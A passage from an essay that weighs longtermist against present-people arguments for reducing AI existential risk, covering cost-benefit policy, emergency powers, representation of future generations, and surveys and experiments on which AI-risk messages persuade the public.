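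They add that safety measures often make each other less useful. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread this decade, and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first probability, and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone would cut the total risk by half a percentage point, but once one is in place, adding the other would cut it by only a quarter of a point.

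This is true, but a quarter of a point may still be worth a great deal, and the risk that cost-benefit analysis leaves in place is small only if one doesn't count future lives. Shulman and Thornley mention a possible project that would cost $1 trillion and cut the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, that is too expensive for the United States alone. But if the project cut the risk of extinction by that much and 10¹⁴ people were still to come, it would save 100 billion lives in expectation, at $10 each.

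The "almost as much" claim is plausible for pandemics and AI safety research, but not for decisions about when to build superintelligence or who controls it. A government that served only living people might launch superintelligence years earlier than the far-future case would allow. Shulman and Thornley themselves list delayed cures for disease among the drawbacks of very cautious regulation. Their calculation counts deaths, so an AI-backed dictatorship that killed few people and lasted forever would barely affect it.

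Their advice can still be right. Suppose the strong policy would cut existential risk by three percentage points but has a 1% chance of surviving in a democracy, while the cost-benefit policy would cut it by one point and has a 20% chance. The expected cuts are 0.03 and 0.2 points, so the cost-benefit policy reduces expected risk nearly seven times as much. These numbers are invented, but at these odds the strong policy would have to be 20 times as effective as the cost-benefit policy just to make up for its unpopularity.

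### What is left for longtermism

Shulman and Thornley would limit longtermists' role in politics to persuasion. Some projects do little for people alive today but could matter enormously later. The main example is a refuge, a large, well-stocked shelter whose occupants could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. It would save only a tiny part of the present population, so it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test.

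But governments can also count what citizens will pay for moral reasons. The US Department of Justice once counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If longtermists persuaded Americans to give an average of $5 a year each for the sake of future generations, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. The refuges might help humanity survive a pandemic or a nuclear winter, but they would probably do little against a hostile superintelligence, which could look for the survivors.

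In return, Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to promise not to push governments, even in private, beyond what citizens will pay for. Otherwise voters may fear that longtermists would sacrifice them given the chance, and refuse to work with them. Because private promises are hard to check, they also suggest writing the spending rule into law. Cremer and Kemp's worry about money remains, though, because a few rich donors could pay for most of the persuasion.

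### Emergencies without longtermism

Basing the case on people alive today doesn't remove the danger that governments will use it to seize power. A threat to eight billion lives is more than enough to justify declaring an emergency, and governments have seized power over much less. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Cremer and Kemp call this habit the "Stomp Reflex". Their best example is the US decision, made for fear of a sudden attack, to let one person order a nuclear launch. Richard Nixon boasted that he could pick up a telephone and "in twenty-five minutes seventy million people will be dead". People accepted giving one person this power because of the danger to those alive at the time, without needing a theory about future generations.

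Claims of urgency can also help companies. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes how people present AGI as inevitable because if one company doesn't build it, another will. This gives governments an excuse not to regulate the AI already in use, and the US government has gone further by putting money and executive power behind American firms. Someone who thinks only about the next ten years can make this argument as easily as a longtermist can.

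Counting only people alive today limits the harm a leader can justify. A one-in-a-million cut in the risk of extinction saves 8,000 living people in expectation, so it couldn't excuse killing 10,000. If 10¹⁴ future lives are included, the same cut saves 100 million. But the limit doesn't protect against a leader who claims to be removing a whole percentage point of risk, because that would save 80 million living people in expectation. Leaders who exaggerate the danger can therefore justify nearly anything, whether or not they count future people.

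If a government says it is protecting people alive today, they can ask for evidence, go to court and vote it out. Future generations cannot dispute claims made on their behalf, so emergency powers over AI should expire unless a legislature renews them, whichever generation they are meant to protect.

### Speaking for people who don't exist yet

Several countries have tried to represent future people in government. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review what public bodies do and make recommendations but can't overrule them. Israel's parliament appointed a commissioner in 2001 who could ask for time to comment on bills, but it never replaced him after his term ended in 2006. Other governments have set goals instead of creating an office. *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024), an article from the Brussels think tank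 CEPS, mentions countries that have committed to preserving four kinds of capital: financial and physical, human, social, and natural. Tyler John and MacAskill have proposed permanent assemblies of randomly chosen citizens whose only job would be to represent future generations.

CEPS prefers such goals because it thinks longtermists care only about survival and so can't weigh one aim against another. MacAskill, however, gives the quality of the future about as much priority as survival. Still, voters can see trade-offs in a list of four goals that they couldn't see in a single enormous number.

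Giving future people votes in proportion to their numbers would be unwise. If 10¹⁴ people are yet to be born, they would outvote the living by 12,500 to one, and whoever voted on their behalf would decide everything. It would be much safer to represent them through an office that can delay decisions, demand evidence and publish objections. The office would be most useful for choices that later generations couldn't reverse, such as giving an AI system permanent control of an army.

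Even a modest office would have to decide whom it represents. A commissioner can reasonably say that people born in 2300 wouldn't want to live under a tyranny that we made permanent. It is harder to say whom the commissioner represents when asking for money to prevent extinction, because if humanity dies out, no one will be alive in 2300. On the total view, the commissioner should ask for the money anyway. On a person-affecting view, only the living, who can already vote, have a claim to it.

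## Which framing do people and institutions respond to?

People who work on AI risk have to decide how to explain it to others, and the reason that persuades most people may not be the right one. A survey can help a campaigner choose a slogan, but it can't show whether AI is dangerous or whether future generations matter.

In 2022, Alexander proposed talking about existential risk instead of longtermism. He thought philosophers who really are longtermists should say so, even if it hurts their public image. But with everyone else he preferred to start with the danger of dying soon, so that their objections would be about whether the danger is real.

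### Goals and means

MacAskill answered in the comments on *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*. He wanted people to promote the goals they care about, or a weaker version of them, rather than one means of reaching them. For example, if someone who cares about animals tells people to eat less meat for their health, some will replace beef with chicken, and more animals will be farmed because chickens are so small. He also mentioned the campaign against nuclear power in the 1970s, which left many environmentalists hostile to one of the best sources of clean energy.

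For a longtermist, preventing extinction is a means to a good future, so MacAskill worried that people recruited through fear of extinction would leave if AI progress slowed, or would overlook dangers such as the lock-in of bad values. Some might even want AI sooner once they realised it could offer them "a digital immortality of bliss".

AI progress has not slowed in the four years since. The worry about recruits who want AI sooner now looks more serious, because Bostrom's timing model shows how someone who counts only people alive today could reasonably want that.

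MacAskill also advised people to promote the ideas they are least likely to give up within ten years. This is a good objection to Alexander's pitch, which relied on a forecast of when powerful AI would arrive. Such forecasts can change in months, while the claim that future generations matter doesn't depend on any date.

One reader replied that nobody will work on AI risk without first accepting the arguments that AI is dangerous, and that people who accept them rarely need longtermism as well, so starting with it would only add a step. The reader also worried that people who reject the philosophy would feel unwelcome in a field that needs them. The reply is convincing for researchers who already want to work on AI, but less so for donors, who by Lifland's cost figures may have good alternatives to funding AI work unless they count future people.

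MacAskill thought longtermism and existential risk both deserved more attention. He suggested promoting both to see which caught on, since people are bad at predicting this.

### Saying what you believe

Lifland doubted that the danger to people alive today is enough to put AI risk ahead of other causes, so he thought it was somewhat dishonest to tell people that it is. A speaker who privately cares most about the far future would be making an argument they don't rely on themselves.

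He felt this most strongly about potential researchers, because they should understand why they are doing the research. He was less sure about donors and even less sure about policymakers. That order is hard to defend, because a misled policymaker can harm millions of people who never heard the argument, while a misled researcher mostly wastes their own career.

Lifland suggested introducing the danger first, then explaining that part of the reason to give it such priority is the long future humanity could have. Climate change could serve as a familiar example of a problem people care about for the sake of future generations. He considered the benefit to the listener a weak argument, because someone who cared only about themselves and their family would probably do better to enjoy life than to spend it on AI alignment.

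The same standard applies to people on the other side. Nanda gives people in the distant future very little weight, so he would mislead his audience if he began with trillions of unborn people. Another reader, who often talked to newcomers to effective altruism, advised speakers to start by stating both their moral views and their beliefs about the danger. In this reader's experience, newcomers took the basic ideas of longtermism more seriously than the claim that AI might kill them, the opposite of what Alexander expected.

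### Testing the words

MacAskill supported his reply with surveys by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that often works for effective altruists. He said that educated members of the public reacted about equally well to longtermism and existential risk. The three most popular messages were that we should prepare for pandemics and other threats to humanity's long-term future, that your children or grandchildren may well face a disaster, and that we should try to give the children of our grandchildren's children a good future.

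A reader objected that the first two are mainly about risk, so the results favour Alexander. That seems right, but none of the three closely resembles Alexander's pitch, since none mentions AI or tells people that they will probably die soon. When the surveys asked how much the government should prepare for each of about ten risks, AI came last, though MacAskill didn't think this meant much.

Rethink Priorities published more detailed tests in *Testing Framings of EA and Longtermism* (2024). In one, about 2,100 American adults rated several ideas. A third saw only each idea's name, a third saw only a description, and a third saw both. Longtermism did badly in all three groups and was the idea people most often chose as their least favourite.

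In another test, about 1,200 British adults rated ideas from 1 (dislike a great deal) to 7 (like a great deal):

| Idea | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI safety | 6.00 |
| Global catastrophic risk reduction | 5.95 |
| Effective giving | 5.65 |
| Longtermism | 4.75 |

The researchers estimated that 78% of people would rate AI safety above longtermism. Longtermism's average rating of 4.75 was still above the midpoint of the scale, which suggests mild approval.

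The descriptions may explain part of the gap. The American test described global catastrophic risk reduction with a list of familiar dangers, including pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids, but described longtermism as a view about influencing a future "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away". People were therefore comparing efforts to stop particular disasters with an abstract moral claim. To test the two reasons fairly, researchers would have to describe the same AI danger both as a threat to the people reading about it and as a threat to future generations.

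Rethink Priorities called these studies pilots and warned readers not to draw strong conclusions from them. But the studies support MacAskill's claim that people are bad at guessing what will be popular. Before publishing, the researchers let users of Manifold, a forecasting site, bet on six of the results, and the market favoured the wrong answer in four.

### Extinction against jobs

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a result less favorable to Alexander. The study was designed to find which messages would get people to act on AI, such as by signing a petition or contacting their representative. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans judged 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of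 four messages each time.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall and came last or second-last in most groups, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked them fourth.

Because the method forces people to choose between messages, it shows only their relative strength. A message could come last and still persuade many people who saw it alone. Three messages are also too few to represent a whole theme. A single line about an AI therapist that made someone doubt reality pulled down the average for mental health, and one badly written sentence could have done the same for extinction. But if the result is right, it is bad news for both the present-day and far-future arguments for fearing AI catastrophe, because the claim that AI might kill you and everyone you know is also an extinction message.

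Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies affect how people respond to AI risk.

Trippenbach and colleagues propose mobilising people over jobs and children, then using that support to pass laws that also help against catastrophe. Outrage over a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot, for example, could lead to compulsory safety tests, independent audits and legal liability for AI companies. MacAskill's warning about means and goals applies more strongly here than it did to Alexander. A parent who joins a campaign to protect children may stop campaigning once chatbots have an age limit. Trippenbach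 and colleagues accept that such campaigns could stall at this point, and say that campaigners would have to keep pushing for broader rules.

### Can a frightening argument change minds?

An argument can still have an effect even if it comes last in a comparison of slogans. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans a packet of three articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI. The packet changed their views substantially, while describing AI in human terms made little difference to readers of other packets. As in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, people answered right after reading, so the effect may not have lasted.

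A larger change came from a public event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Eliezer Yudkowsky, spoke for about 13 minutes, then discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin and took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares 89 people's estimates, before and after the event, of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded.

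The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Of the 89 people, 29 gave a higher answer after the event, 6 gave a lower one and 54 gave the same one. The effect was strongest among newcomers. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

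This audience was very unusual. Its members had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and 93% of them already thought the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About half of the roughly 180 people in the room didn't complete both surveys, so they aren't in the comparison. Some of those who did may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker, who also helped write the study. The event shows that an hour of argument can change the views of interested people, at least immediately afterwards. It doesn't show that the argument was correct, and no second audience heard about future generations instead.

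Making a danger feel personal may not be enough to change what people want done about it. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write stories with an AI system about how a policy failure would affect their own lives. In the experiment on science funding, cuts to the training of doctors meant a 14-month wait for a specialist. In the one on satellites, a cyberattack disrupted daily life. Writing a story made both problems feel closer than reading an expert's story on the same subject did, by almost the same amount (0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations). But it raised support for action by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites and only 0.16 for science funding.

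The phrase "you and everyone you know" relies on an assumption that people will back action against a danger once it feels close to them. Both experiments tested this assumption, though neither was about AI risk. It held much better for satellites than for science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect for satellites because the subject divides people less.

### What Americans think about extinction

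Most Americans will say that they are worried about AI. How many fear extinction depends heavily on the question, as a comparison of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), YouGov and Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, makes clear:

| Source | Result |
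|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 73% are concerned that AI could threaten human survival |
| The Express Tribune | About two-thirds see a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity |
| YouGov | 41% are concerned that a technology of some kind will end the human race |
| Jain | 27% think AI is likely to make humanity extinct |

People can easily be "concerned" about something without expecting it to happen, which probably explains much of the difference between 73% and 27%. Other worries are more common, with 84% of people in the YouGov survey concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 79% about its effect on children's development.

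Believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to make people only slightly more likely to treat it as a political priority, which is awkward for anyone who hopes that fear of extinction will move people to act. In Jain's poll of 3,008 registered voters, from May and June 2026, only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI off that list, while about 2% thought it likely and included AI. So about one in 13 of those who expect extinction named AI, compared with about one in 18 of everyone else.

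They may think politicians can't do anything about it, or they may not believe it the way they believe that rents are rising. The poll can't distinguish between these explanations.

Support for action is nevertheless broad. Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of independent safety standards for AI companies, far more than the 27% in Jain's poll who expect extinction. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), eight in ten want AI kept under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans would like to slow AI development but not stop it. A politician who wants safety rules therefore has little need to convince voters that they are about to die, and even less to convince them that 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake. It is harder to make voters care enough about AI safety to base their vote on it.

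Opinion about extinction has also become more partisan. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern among liberals rises from 42% in 2023 to 61% now, while concern among conservatives barely changes, from 45% to 44%. Both groups face the same risk, so this divergence is a good reason not to treat opinion polls as evidence about the danger itself.

Polls can't settle the moral question either. Even if most people dislike the word "longtermism", future people may still matter. Many of those who dislike the word would probably agree that we should leave a good world to our great-grandchildren. That belief is much weaker than the far-future case, but it conflicts with counting only people alive today.

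### The reasons institutions give

Appeals to future generations were easiest to find around 2022. The FTX Future Fund offered to improve "humanity's long-term prospects", and the Long-Term Future Fund made the same appeal through its name. 80,000 Hours also invokes future people when it explains how it ranks problems, in its example of the broken glass and its comparison of two nuclear wars.

Some wording fits either framing. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave Rethink Priorities $88,240 to test how the public responds to different "branding strategies". It listed the grant under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", which is close to one of the phrases that did best in the tests. A global catastrophe would be terrible for people alive today and might also damage the far future, and the heading doesn't indicate which matters more. The foundation's staff may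 also have had several reasons for the grant.

The best-known public statement on AI risk is also compatible with both framings. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement signed by hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It calls for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". It doesn't specify whose deaths or which generations make extinction so bad, so people who fear for their own children and people thinking about the next million years can both sign it. In a poll that July, 70% of American voters agreed with the statement, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

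The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appeals directly to people alive today, who would be the ones to die. Trippenbach and colleagues expect this kind of bold message to fail with the general public because it catches people's attention and then triggers their defences against thoughts of death. At Harvard, the title drew an audience that was already worried, which is compatible with their view.

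Governments use both framings, though in different places. The US Congress's legal definitions of existential and global catastrophic risk don't require anyone to value people who might never be born. Wales has a commissioner for future generations, but the office has no special role in preventing extinction.

Open wording lets people cooperate without first agreeing on population ethics, but difficulties arise when they have to choose between policies. Two people who signed the same sentence about extinction may discover that one wants superintelligence many years sooner than the other, in the hope of living to see a cure for ageing.
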